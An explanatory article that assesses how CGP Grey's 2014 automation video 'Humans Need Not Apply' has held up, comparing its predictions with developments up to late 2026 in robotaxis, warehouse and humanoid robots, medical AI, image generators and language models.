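# CGP Grey's "Humans Need Not Apply": how its predictions have held up since 2014

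## The 2014 video and what it predicted

"Humans Need Not Apply" is a 15-minute documentary about automation and work by CGP Grey, who makes explanatory videos. He published it on YouTube on 13 August 2014. Grey argues that machines will soon do so much mental and physical work that many people will have no labour to offer that anyone would pay for. Economists call it technological unemployment when people lose work permanently because machines do it more cheaply.

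News sites and blogs picked up the video within days. In *Bots already run the N.Y. Stock Exchange*, a column on *Fortune*'s site dated 17 August, Elmer-DeWitt (2014) wrote that Google had in mind the future Grey described. Much of the early reaction was alarm. In *Humans need not apply*, a post for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Roggeveen called the video "terrifying". Teachers also took it up, and AI4K12's *Humans Need Not Apply*, an entry in a catalogue of classroom resources on AI, recommends it for middle school and up. Grey later changed the title to "Humans Are Becoming Horses", according to Wikipedia's article *Humans Need Not Apply*.

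Grey explained why he made the video in Cortex's *Is AI Still Doom?*, the tenth-anniversary episode from August 2024. He usually makes videos because a subject interests him, but he made this one to get an idea into public conversation, since he thought too few people were considering that automation might be different this time. He used stock footage, which was unusual for his channel, mainly for practical reasons. Fifteen minutes was very long for a YouTube video in 2014, and animating it alone would have taken him far too long. Footage also let him show real machines. The credits, which HN Theater's *Hacker News Comments on Humans Need Not Apply* reproduces, include warehouse robots from Kiva Systems, a hospital pharmacy robot, a coffee machine, Caterpillar's automation project and a painting robot at the University of Konstanz.

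That choice also affected the order of the argument, and Grey put the robots first because viewers could see them. The part he cared about came later and was meant for people who work at computers, who had always thought they were safe from automation. In the anniversary episode, he called them the "creative class" and the "intellectual class". Hurley recalled telling a friend when the video came out that it was really good but that a machine would never take his own job. Grey was delighted and said Hurley was exactly the person he had been talking to.

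### The argument

Grey starts with the history of tools. For thousands of years people have built machines, which he calls mechanical muscles, to spare themselves physical labour. These machines made societies richer because the people they replaced on farms could do other work, which was increasingly mental. Grey calls machines that do mental work mechanical minds. Once these are good and cheap enough, he argues, displaced workers can no longer move into mental work as they did before.

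Grey argues that the real change comes from "last decade's stuff getting cheaper and faster" rather than from new inventions, in a passage quoted in D'Arcy Norman's blog post *Humans Need Not Apply* (2014). His example is Baxter, a two-armed factory robot from Rethink Robotics. Older industrial robots were expensive and did one job, but Baxter could learn multiple tasks from a worker's demonstrations, and Grey said it cost less than an average worker's annual pay. Scientific American's *Need a Hug?* gives the launch price as $22,000, about a year and a half of full-time pay at the federal minimum wage.

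Such a robot doesn't have to be fast, either. Grey reasons that a robot working at a tenth of human speed is still worth having if it costs a hundredth as much per hour, and his arithmetic is right, since each unit of work would then cost a tenth as much. He compares Baxter to the computers of the 1980s, which were early, clumsy general-purpose machines. Computers became cheap because one machine had many uses and therefore a huge market, and Grey expected the same to happen with robots. Vice's *Why Automation Today Is Like Computers in the 1980s*, published the same day as the video, took its headline from this comparison.

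Grey's argument that cheap machines make automation inevitable rests on two premises. The first is that technology improves "at a rate that biology can't match", so machines will eventually do better at the tasks that people do better today. The second is that "economics always wins", meaning that an employer who can buy the same work for less will do so, and competitors will have to follow. The post *Humans need not apply* on Jason Kottke's blog presents the argument as a sum, in which the two premises add up to "Automation is inevitable". Grey answers the objection that unions will prevent this by saying that history is full of workers who fought the technology that would replace them, and that they always lost.

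Many viewers would have had a different objection, that no programmer could ever write down the rules of their job. Grey grants that this may be true but says it does not matter, because programmers at the leading edge now write software that learns from examples instead of writing down the rules themselves. Such software can pick up skills that its makers could not have spelled out.

Grey answers the old argument that new technology has always brought new jobs by imagining two horses talking in the early 1900s. One is worried about the car. The other replies that machines have so far only made life better for horses, by freeing them from hauling on farms, carrying mail across the continent and charging in the cavalry. It adds that city work is comfortable, the cities are filling with people, and if cars do catch on, there will be jobs for horses that no horse can yet imagine. The horse population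 peaked in 1915 and then fell. Grey argues that no economic law guarantees better jobs for horses as technology improves. He says everyone can see that such a law would be silly for horses, but people stop seeing this when the same claim is made about humans.

Grey argues that horses lost their jobs because their work was no longer worth what they cost to keep. "There's little work a horse can do that pays for its housing and hay," he says. The horses had not become lazy, and retraining would not have helped them. He expects many capable people to end up in the same position, "unemployable through no fault of their own".

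He does not say that all work will disappear. Some horses still have jobs. Mic's *A Simple Video Explains Exactly Why We All Need to Worry* quotes him as saying that the change will come "not immediately, not everywhere", but on a scale large enough to be a serious problem for an unprepared society. Grey proposes no remedy, and ends by asking viewers to start thinking about one.

### The forecasts

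The table lists Grey's claims about particular kinds of work in the video's order. It separates the machines he presented as working in 2014 from what he expected to follow.

| Subject | Working in 2014, according to Grey | What he expected | What would bear him out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxter | A cheap robot that learns by demonstration | General-purpose robots in many low-skill manual jobs | Wide commercial use of one robot for many tasks |
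| Self-driving vehicles | Google's test cars; driverless carts in warehouses | The end of about 3 million US transport jobs, and 70 million worldwide | Ordinary trips and deliveries with no driver; fewer people driving for a living |
| Office and legal work | Stock-trading programs, computer-written news, software that searches legal documents | Software in place of people who type and click | Less hiring of clerks, junior lawyers and programmers for work that software now does |
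| Watson and doctors | IBM's question-answering system, giving guidance on cancer treatment | Machines that diagnose more accurately than doctors | Hospitals that rely on machine diagnosis in routine care |
| Creative work | Programs that compose, paint and write | No safe haven for artists and writers | Customers who buy machine-made work where they used to pay a person |
| The whole workforce | Machines able to do much of the work in occupations with 45% of workers | Unemployment above the 25% of the Great Depression | A lasting fall in the share of people with jobs |

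Grey used the word "autos" for self-driving vehicles of every size, including the small carts that move shelves around a warehouse, because he wanted viewers to think beyond the car. He extrapolated his worldwide figure of 70 million jobs from the American figure of three million. The world had about 23 times as many people as the United States in 2014, and 23 times three million is 69 million. The extrapolation is valid only if other countries employ drivers at roughly the American rate.

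Grey was blunt about creative work, telling the viewer who feels safe as a "special creative snowflake", "Well guess what, you're not that special." The American Alliance of Museums' *Futurist Friday* picked out this passage for museum staff. Grey also argued that even if the public insisted on human art, creative work could not employ everyone who had lost a job elsewhere, because artists live by being popular and only a few people can be popular at once.

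### Where the 45% comes from

Near the end, Grey shows a list of American occupations ranked by number of workers. Barker noted in *Humans Need Not Apply* that the first fairly new occupation on the list is computer programmer, at number 33. The 32 above it are old kinds of work and together make up 45% of the workforce. In *How Vulnerable is Our Economy to Automation?*, Miessler (2014) believed the data came from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

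Grey draws two conclusions from this list. The first is that new kinds of work employ comparatively few people, so it would be rash to count on them to absorb everyone else. The second is that nearly all of the old occupations are easy to automate, and existing technology could push unemployment past the Depression's 25% fairly soon. For that to happen, machines would have to eliminate a little over half of the jobs on the list (25 divided by 45 is 0.56), and the people who lost them would have to find no other work.

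Grey reached the 45% figure by adding up the number of workers in whole occupations, without estimating how much of each occupation's work a machine could do. The total also depends on how statisticians divide work into occupations, and a new kind of work can go unnoticed under an old job title.

Grey's figure is easily confused with a better-known one from the same period. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. *The Economist* gave the figure wide publicity in January 2014, and Slate's *Humans Need Not Apply* (2014), an article about Grey's video, opened with it and added a horizon of two decades. Unlike Grey, Frey and Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations. They then added up employment in those that scored above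 70%. Their total can include telemarketers, who are too few to make Grey's list, and it excludes very large occupations that are hard to automate, which Grey counts in full. The two results are only two percentage points apart by coincidence. Frey and Osborne also addressed a different question from Grey, since they estimated what computers could take over and did not forecast how many people would be out of work.

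### What counts as a hit

Grey speaks with the same assurance about a robot already on sale and about the future of medicine, so anyone scoring the predictions has to sort them first. He acknowledged this weakness in the anniversary episode, saying that he had found no way to signal how confident he was in each claim without making a video tedious.

Grey's statements about 2014 can be checked against the technology of that year. His claim that "the robots are here right now" was true of trading software and warehouse carts. Whether it was true of Google's cars and Watson depends more on what "here" means, because a machine that works in a trial with staff standing by may be far from being a product.

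A fair test of Grey's predictions about what machines would do is whether machines now do that work for paying customers, without a person doing it alongside them. A demonstration is not enough, and a product that its maker has withdrawn counts against him. It should not matter whether the machine is the one he named. If Baxter failed but another cheap general-purpose robot succeeded, his prediction about robots was still correct, even though he was wrong about Baxter.

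The timing is harder to pin down, because Grey says little more than "soon enough." He later told Hurley that in 2014 he had expected self-driving cars to be common within ten years, and that he would be able to order one like a taxi. Ten years is therefore a reasonable deadline for the machines he described as already working. It would be a harsh one for the workforce as a whole, for which the two decades that Slate attached to the 47% figure give a more generous deadline of 2034.

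The forecast about jobs needs a separate test, because a machine can master a task without reducing employment in the occupation. Firms may sell more of a service that has become cheaper, or move their staff to the parts of the job that the machine cannot do. Even a steep fall in employment in one occupation would not prove Grey right, because farm work shrank enormously in the twentieth century and the people who left it found other jobs. The horse analogy predicts a worse outcome, in which a growing number of people lose their work to machines and cannot find other work that pays enough to live on, even when the economy is otherwise healthy.

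## Driverless cars and robots from 2014 to 2026

Self-driving cars were Grey's main example of a machine that had already arrived. "They're here and they work," he said in the video, citing hundreds of thousands of miles driven in California without human intervention. He argued that the cars only had to be better than human drivers, not perfect, and he thought they already were.

Grey had the mileage right. Google announced in April 2014 that its test cars had driven themselves for nearly 700,000 miles. But a trained driver sat behind the wheel and took over fairly often. Google's first report to California's regulators, for September 2014 to November 2015, lists 341 occasions in about 424,000 miles when the software gave up control or the test driver took it. At that rate, a car driven 13,500 miles a year, roughly the American average, would have needed a person to take over about 11 times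 a year. Google concluded from simulations that its cars would have hit something 13 times over the whole distance if the test drivers had not stepped in. The cars still needed an attentive driver, so they could not have worked as driverless taxis.

The industry was no more cautious than Grey, and Google, General Motors, Ford and Tesla all missed the dates they gave for driverless cars. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. General Motors planned a robotaxi service, meaning taxis with no human driver in the car, for 2019, and Ford promised one for 2021. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

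On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The car's operator was looking at a phone. Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020.

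That same year the first real robotaxi service opened to the public. Google's project had by then become a separate company, Waymo. It launched in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Waymo's main rival was Cruise, owned by General Motors. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran into her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

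### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo told reporters on 17 November 2026 that it was providing "over half a million trips each week", according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company. *Alphabet's robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership* (Mathews, 2024) reported 100,000 weekly trips three days before Grey's anniversary episode. Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing the service to 14 cities by the count in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) reported that the company had about 4,000 cars in October and hoped to have 20,000 by the end of 2027.

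Most of Waymo's cars are still in a few cities. In *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, Herger (2026) cites Bloomberg figures of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, but only about 100 in Dallas and a few dozen in Denver. Growth has also been uneven. In February, Waymo's co-chief executive told Bloomberg that the company would pass a million paid rides a week by the end of the year (Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo announced 500,000 a week in late March and has given no higher figure since.

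Weekly driverless mileage rose from about 3.9 million in the second quarter to 6 million in late November, and FutureSearch infers from this that Waymo's service has kept expanding. The Californian data are a reason for some caution. According to Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Waymo drove 18% more miles there in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides, and 47.9% of the miles had no rider aboard. September was still a record month, at about 357,000 rides a week.

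Tesla started later and is much smaller. It began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee monitoring from inside each car, and began offering rides without a monitor in January 2026. In June 2026 the unsupervised service covered the whole Austin area with only about 20 cars, according to the Chinese business reporter 刘 (2026), in *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*. Musk had wanted 500 by the end of 2025. Growth then picked up. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reports that unsupervised miles rose from 380,000 in late July to more than a million by 3 September. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that this may include miles with a monitor in the car. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-door model with no steering wheel or pedals, now operates in Austin and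 Dallas.

Outside the United States the largest service is Chinese. Baidu reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025.

Driverless trucks are further behind. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025, then put an observer back in the driver's seat within weeks because the truck's manufacturer asked for one. By October its trucks had covered 100,000 driverless miles, about what one long-haul trucker drives in a year.

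Ordinary people can now hail a driverless taxi in a good number of American cities, which is what Grey had in mind, though it came about two years after his deadline. He also said the only open question was how quickly self-driving cars would replace ordinary ones, but this replacement has barely begun. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, and Waymo, at 6 million miles a week, accounts for roughly one mile in every 10,000.

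### Are they better than human drivers?

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which IIHS published in July, is the best independent comparison of driverless cars and human drivers. It is hard to count crashes in the same way for both, because companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage to the federal government, while around half of all crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police.

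The researchers started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. After they merged duplicates and removed incidents that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, 736 remained. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. They found that 22% would or might have met that standard. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles of driving. For human drivers, they used police reports from the same urban areas, covering 222 billion miles. They excluded freeway driving for both groups because Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use freeways.

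| Area | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The sample of only 64 crashes leaves some uncertainty, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 75% lower, so chance cannot explain the overall result. The Austin figure is based on too little driving to mean much. The reduction was especially large for running into the vehicle in front, which Waymo's cars did 91% less often than human drivers.

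Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, though this figure slightly overstates the cars' safety because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to hurt. The study also can't show whether the cars kill fewer people. It found no fatal Waymo crash, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one in 50 million miles, so there is a fair chance of seeing none by luck.

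Waymo publishes a comparison over a much longer distance, 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death (about three instead of about 58). These results depend heavily on the human benchmark. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues uses 1.27. Waymo's benchmark includes an allowance for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Even against the lower benchmark, Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 would be about half the human rate.

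On this evidence, Waymo's cars are safer than the average human driver on the mapped city streets where they operate. That average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a careful, sober driver would be a harder standard to meet. Researchers can't tell whether the result also holds for Tesla or any other company, because only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

### Why it took so long

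Nearly all driving consists of easy tasks: keeping to a lane, stopping at lights and following other traffic. Google's cars did these well in 2014. The remaining problem was a very long list of rare situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light or a fire hose lying across the street. If there is a person at the wheel, the software can hand over control in these situations, but a robotaxi has to handle them itself or at least stop somewhere safe.

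Engineers learn slowly about rare situations because cars seldom encounter them. Something that happens once in 100,000 miles would have come up about seven times in all the driving Google had done by April 2014. Each improvement also takes more driving than the last, because halving the failure rate doubles the distance engineers must drive to find the same number of new failures. Simulation helps, but only with situations that somebody has thought of or recorded.

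Showing that a car is safe enough takes even more driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was below the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If the true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, and dividing 3 by the average rate gives 275 million. Google's cars had driven 700,000 miles, about 0.25% of that distance, so nobody in 2014 could have known that they were already safer than human drivers.

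Waymo also has to prepare each city separately. Before its planned launch in Germany, it is mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Claims Journal reports that Waymo can sometimes go from mapping to paid rides within months, but takes much longer where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. California approved a large expansion only in August 2026. Problems can also return on types of road the cars already use. Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July.

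People still help the cars remotely. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter of 2026 at which Waymo's remote staff assisted a car, about one every 200 miles. With more than 2,100 cars in the state, that is less than one per car per day. So one remote worker can look after many cars, and the service passes the test of doing the work without a person alongside. But Waymo has to pay those workers, along with the people who clean, charge and repair the cars. The finance chief of Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, told 刘's newspaper that a cheaper vehicle gives little advantage unless these running costs fall too. Economics may yet favour robotaxis, in line with Grey's rule that "economics always wins", but removing the driver's wage was not enough to guarantee it.

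### Grey's own explanation

Grey went back to the subject in the anniversary episode of Cortex and called criticism of his timeline "totally fair". By coincidence he had spent much of that year in Phoenix, where Waymo's cars were all over the place. He found them so unremarkable that he never took the time to ride in one. Most seemed to have a family of tourists inside, filming the empty driver's seat. He had expected such cars to be common everywhere by then, and told Hurley that they existed only in Phoenix and San Francisco. (Waymo had in fact started in Los Angeles too.)

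Grey blamed public attitudes more than technology. When he rewatched the video, he called its line about cars needing only to be better than people "the wrongest thing I've said in the video". He now thought that people demand perfection from driverless cars, as they do from airlines, because they would rather run a higher risk that they control than a lower one that someone else controls. Hurley disagreed about the reason. He thought that people want someone to blame after a crash, and that it is hard to blame an algorithm.

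Good evidence suggests that people hold driverless cars to a higher standard than human drivers. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state road-safety officials, said in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that "we have expected autonomous vehicles (AVs) to be flawless" while accepting the human record. Streetsblog USA (2026) described the human standard as "way too low" in its headline on the IIHS results. Federal investigators opened an inquiry after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school and caused minor injuries. Teoh and colleagues write that one notorious crash each was enough to shut down Uber's and Cruise's programmes.

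But neither programme is an example of the public rejecting a car known to be safer than a human driver. *The New York Times* reported after the Tempe crash that Uber's cars were struggling to go 13 miles without the operator stepping in. Cruise got into trouble with regulators partly because it had not fully reported what its car did to the pedestrian, and General Motors said it quit because of the time and money needed to expand.

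Arizona is a better test because public caution was about as small an obstacle there as it could be. Its governor had welcomed self-driving cars since 2015 and explicitly allowed them to operate without a driver from 2018. Waymo still drove only 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020, but by 2024 it was driving 20.9 million a year there. Tesla's experience in Texas was similar. Musk had permission to operate and strong reasons to hurry, yet he kept the unsupervised fleet at about 20 cars in the first half of 2026 while he waited for better software.

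Technical difficulties therefore explain most of the delay up to 2020, when no company could safely run driverless cars on a large scale. Public expectations probably matter more now, because they affect how quickly cities and regulators let a service grow. They also add to the engineering work, since meeting a higher standard means handling more rare situations. Grey was too hard on the line he picked out. His claim that the cars were already better than people was a more serious mistake.

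He was more impressed by his parents' car, which had a test version of Tesla's driver-assistance software. A few months earlier it had driven competently but oddly. Tesla had since replaced the hand-written driving rules with a neural network trained on video of human drivers, and Grey found the car's driving "spooky" because it was so much like a person's. He expected the same method to speed up the development of other physical machines, which overall had "not progressed as fast as I thought it would".

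### The other machines

Baxter did not become the cheap general-purpose worker that Grey expected. Its maker, Rethink Robotics, closed in October 2018 after disappointing sales. The robot's springy joints made it safe to stand next to but less precise than many factory jobs require. Other companies had more success with fairly cheap arms that work near people, and Denmark's Universal Robots had sold 50,000 by 2020. Factories usually set up such an arm for one task and leave it there. Grey had predicted a machine that moves between tasks, so his prediction was at best partly right.

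Sedasys, a Johnson & Johnson machine that sedated patients for procedures such as colonoscopies, was a clearer failure. American regulators approved it in 2013, and it cost far less per patient than an anaesthetist. By Grey's reasoning, it should have succeeded because it was cheaper, but anaesthetists opposed it, hospitals bought few, and the company stopped selling it in 2016. The Briggo coffee kiosk found paying customers, and the Costa Coffee chain bought the company in 2020, but robot baristas are still a novelty compared with ordinary cafés.

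Grey was right about mine trucks. Caterpillar's self-driving trucks have hauled ore commercially in Western Australia since 2013, and about 690 were operating worldwide by the end of 2024. A mine is much easier to drive in than a city because the operator maps the whole site, controls who enters it and can send the trucks' positions to every other vehicle.

Warehouses have the same advantage, and Grey told Hurley that his prediction about them "totally has come to pass". Amazon, which had bought Kiva Systems in 2012, announced its millionth warehouse robot in July 2025. Many are the small carts that Grey meant by "autos", which carry shelves across floors that people mostly stay off. Picking one item out of a crowded bin was harder to automate. In 2025, Amazon introduced a robot with a sense of touch for this task and said it could handle about three-quarters of the items in its warehouses.

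General-purpose robots were doing little paid work at the start of 2026. The logistics company GXO has used Digit, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics, to lift plastic bins onto a conveyor at a warehouse near Atlanta since June 2024. Agility reported in November 2025 that Digit had moved more than 100,000 bins there, or about 200 a day, which is perhaps an hour or two's work for a person. At a BMW factory in South Carolina, robots from the company Figure spent 11 months loading metal parts for welding. Although the bodies of both kinds of robot could do many jobs, each customer was paying for only one.

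The nearest thing to Baxter's original promise is Neo, a humanoid robot for household chores. The company 1X began taking orders for it in October 2025 at $20,000, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. When an owner requests a chore that Neo has not learned, a 1X employee can operate the robot by remote control.

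## Image generators and language models since 2022, and Grey's response

In 2014 Grey had much less evidence for his claims about office, professional and creative work than for those about robots and cars. To show that machines could be creative, he used the video's background music, which a program called Emily Howell had composed. He said that listeners in a blind test could not tell the program's music from a human composer's.

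The program's author, David Cope, was a composer and professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz. He gave it feedback as it composed and chose which pieces to release. The best-known blind test was of his earlier program, EMI, which imitated famous composers. At the University of Oregon in 1997, an audience heard three pieces and took EMI's for the real Bach. The result was striking, but Cope had spent years preparing EMI for this kind of imitation, and few people were paying for its music.

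Grey cited financial news as an example of automated writing. The Associated Press began automating its reports on company earnings in the summer of 2014, using software that inserted each company's figures into prewritten sentences. Mic reported that software was already writing some newspaper articles, "though not this one", and Elmer-DeWitt counted his own job among those at risk. Such software could not have written either piece, because it could only report numbers it was given.

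Grey's example of a machine doctor was IBM's Watson, which beat two champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM then made medicine, especially cancer, its main goal, according to Aventine's *How IBM’s Big Bet Failed*. Grey said in the video that Watson was already giving guidance on lung cancer at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York hospital, but doctors there were still training it.

IBM's Watson never did the job of a doctor. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on a Watson project and shelved it without using it to treat patients. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations. Doctors had trained the system on a small number of invented patients, so its advice reflected those doctors' preferences more than the outcomes of real cases. IBM agreed to sell much of its health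 business to an investment firm in 2022.

### Learning from human work

Grey only briefly mentioned software that learns from examples, near the end of the video, though he had tried early versions of it at college. Vice predicted that machines able to teach themselves would greatly accelerate the robot economy.

Such software is usually a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Training changes those values little by little until the network's output resembles the examples.

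A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text. The training procedure compares each prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the model's internal values to make that word more likely. After a vast number of predictions, the model has picked up grammar, facts, programming languages and some ability to reason, since all of these improve its predictions. An image generator learns from pictures with captions. The training procedure covers each picture with random specks, and the model learns to remove them using the caption as a guide. It can then produce a new picture from only random specks and a caption. Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, learned from about two billion pictures on the web.

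This method suits any job that leaves a large record of finished work. Writers, illustrators and programmers had been putting their work online for decades, but nobody had a comparable record of how people's hands move when they pack a box. This difference largely explains why software overtook the robots that Grey had put first.

Grey also overstated how widely machine learning was used by 2014. Elmer-DeWitt quotes him as saying that the stock market was mostly "bots that taught themselves to trade stocks", but most automated trading at the time followed strategies that people had designed.

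### Music, writing, code and medicine by late 2026

The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and on peak days they make up more than half of all uploads, according to its *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026). In a survey of 9,000 people that Deezer published in November 2025, 97% could not correctly say which of three tracks were AI-generated. Grey's 2014 claim about Emily Howell is now true of software that anyone can use.

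Hardly anyone chooses to listen to these tracks, however. They draw 1% to 3% of Deezer's streams, and up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, typically played by software to collect royalties. At that rate, genuine plays would be less than half a percent of all listening on Deezer (15% of 3% is 0.45%). Deezer keeps this share down by labeling AI tracks and leaving them out of its recommendations. Streaming figures also leave out the customers who matter most to Grey's prediction, such as businesses that used to commission music for advertisements and now generate it.

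Writing shows a similar gap. Graphite, a marketing firm, ran AI-detection software on 65,000 English-language web articles and estimated in 2025 that AI was writing about half of new ones, but that people had written 86% of those that ranked in Google's search results. Detection software makes mistakes, so these shares are uncertain, but the difference is large.

Much of this machine-written text is poor, but the technology can now produce better. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked writers from graduate writing programmes and several language models to produce short passages in the style of 50 award-winning authors. Readers compared the passages without knowing who had written them. Expert readers strongly preferred the human versions when the models had only instructions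 and samples, but they preferred ChatGPT's versions for both style and quality after the researchers trained it further on one author's complete works. The training and writing cost a median of $81 per author. The passages were no longer than 450 words, so the result does not extend to whole novels.

Progress in code has been faster still, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that its AI agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring the training of new models to 25% for writing the code that runs finished ones. This work meets the test of a machine doing the job without a person alongside, though someone still has to check which tasks failed.

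In medicine, Grey predicted that a machine doctor would be as far away as a phone and that people would need fewer general practitioners. The first part has come true in that anyone can ask a language model a medical question, and OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health. It is less clear whether they get good advice. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems. The language models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. This was partly because they left out important symptoms when consulting the models. The study used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better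 at prompting users for missing information.

The results are better when the user is a professional. A 2025 study by OpenAI and the clinic operator Penda Health covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 Penda clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians who had a language model checking their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than colleagues without it. In January 2026 Utah started a trial in which software from Doctronic renews routine prescriptions on its own, with doctors reviewing only the first 250 in each class of drug. Grey was right that machines would become useful in diagnosis, but hospitals still leave most decisions to doctors.

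### Grey on image generators, September 2022

Grey returned to creative machines in *The Ethics of AI Art*, the Cortex episode of 5 September 2022. His attention had been caught by a series of invented film stills, made with OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, that put Kermit the Frog into *Blade Runner 2049*, *The Matrix* and *Spirited Away*. He could not think of another recent technology that had improved as quickly. He told Hurley he would be "terrified" if he worked in graphic design.

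Grey thought image generators would go through the stock-photography industry and "just destroy its existence very fast". He reasoned that a customer who needs a picture of three people in a room looking at a presentation, with a particular laptop on the table, would rather type that description than search for a photograph that matches it.

The two largest stock-photo companies were still operating more than two years later. Getty Images had revenue of $926 million in 2022 and $939 million in 2024, a small decline after inflation. Shutterstock's revenue grew from $828 million to $935 million over the same period, partly because it bought a competitor and sold its pictures to AI developers as training material, which brought in $104 million in 2023. The two companies agreed in January 2025 to merge. Image generators could replace their catalogues more easily than their businesses, because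 Getty sells news and sports photographs, which must show real events, and both companies offer customers legal protection that a free image generator does not. On Adobe's stock site, AI-generated pictures made up nearly half the collection by spring 2025. Grey correctly predicted that customers would accept generated pictures, but "very fast" was wrong for the industry.

His other forecasts that day held up better. When people said that image generators would never make video, he replied that video is "just a sequence of still images" and needs only more computing. Later that month, Meta announced a system that turned text into short clips, and by May 2025 Google's Veo 3 could add matching speech.

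Hurley objected that a computer could only remix what people had made. Grey agreed that this was true in 2022 but didn't think it would always be. He had watched critics complain about textures and then about garbled lettering, and the next version had improved both. He expected later versions to overcome the complaint about originality too. Originality is hard to judge in art, where human work also borrows heavily. It is easier to test in mathematics, because a method that nobody knew cannot be a copy, and there the evidence supports Grey. In May 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply certain grids of numbers in 48 steps, where the best comparable method had needed 49 since 1969.

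Grey was less comfortable with how the systems learned. While reading about a technique for copying an artist's style from a few pictures, he followed a credit to one of the artists and discovered she had died of cancer. The researchers stated on their page that the reproductions were for non-commercial use only. "It feels really awful," he said.

### Language models, weeks before ChatGPT

By the next episode, *AI Art Will Make Marionettes Of Us All Before It Destroys The World*, Grey could run an image generator on his own Mac. In the episode, released on 19 October 2022, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he argued that people were paying attention to the wrong machines. He said pictures were easy to understand, but language models were "the much bigger deal".

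He gave two examples. The first was a question about a man looking at the most famous painting in a French museum. The painting's artist reminds the man of a cartoon character, and the model had to work out which country the object carried by that character came from. The model went from the *Mona Lisa* to Leonardo da Vinci, then to the Ninja Turtle Leonardo, his katana and Japan. Hurley had failed to answer the question because he had forgotten who painted the *Mona Lisa*.

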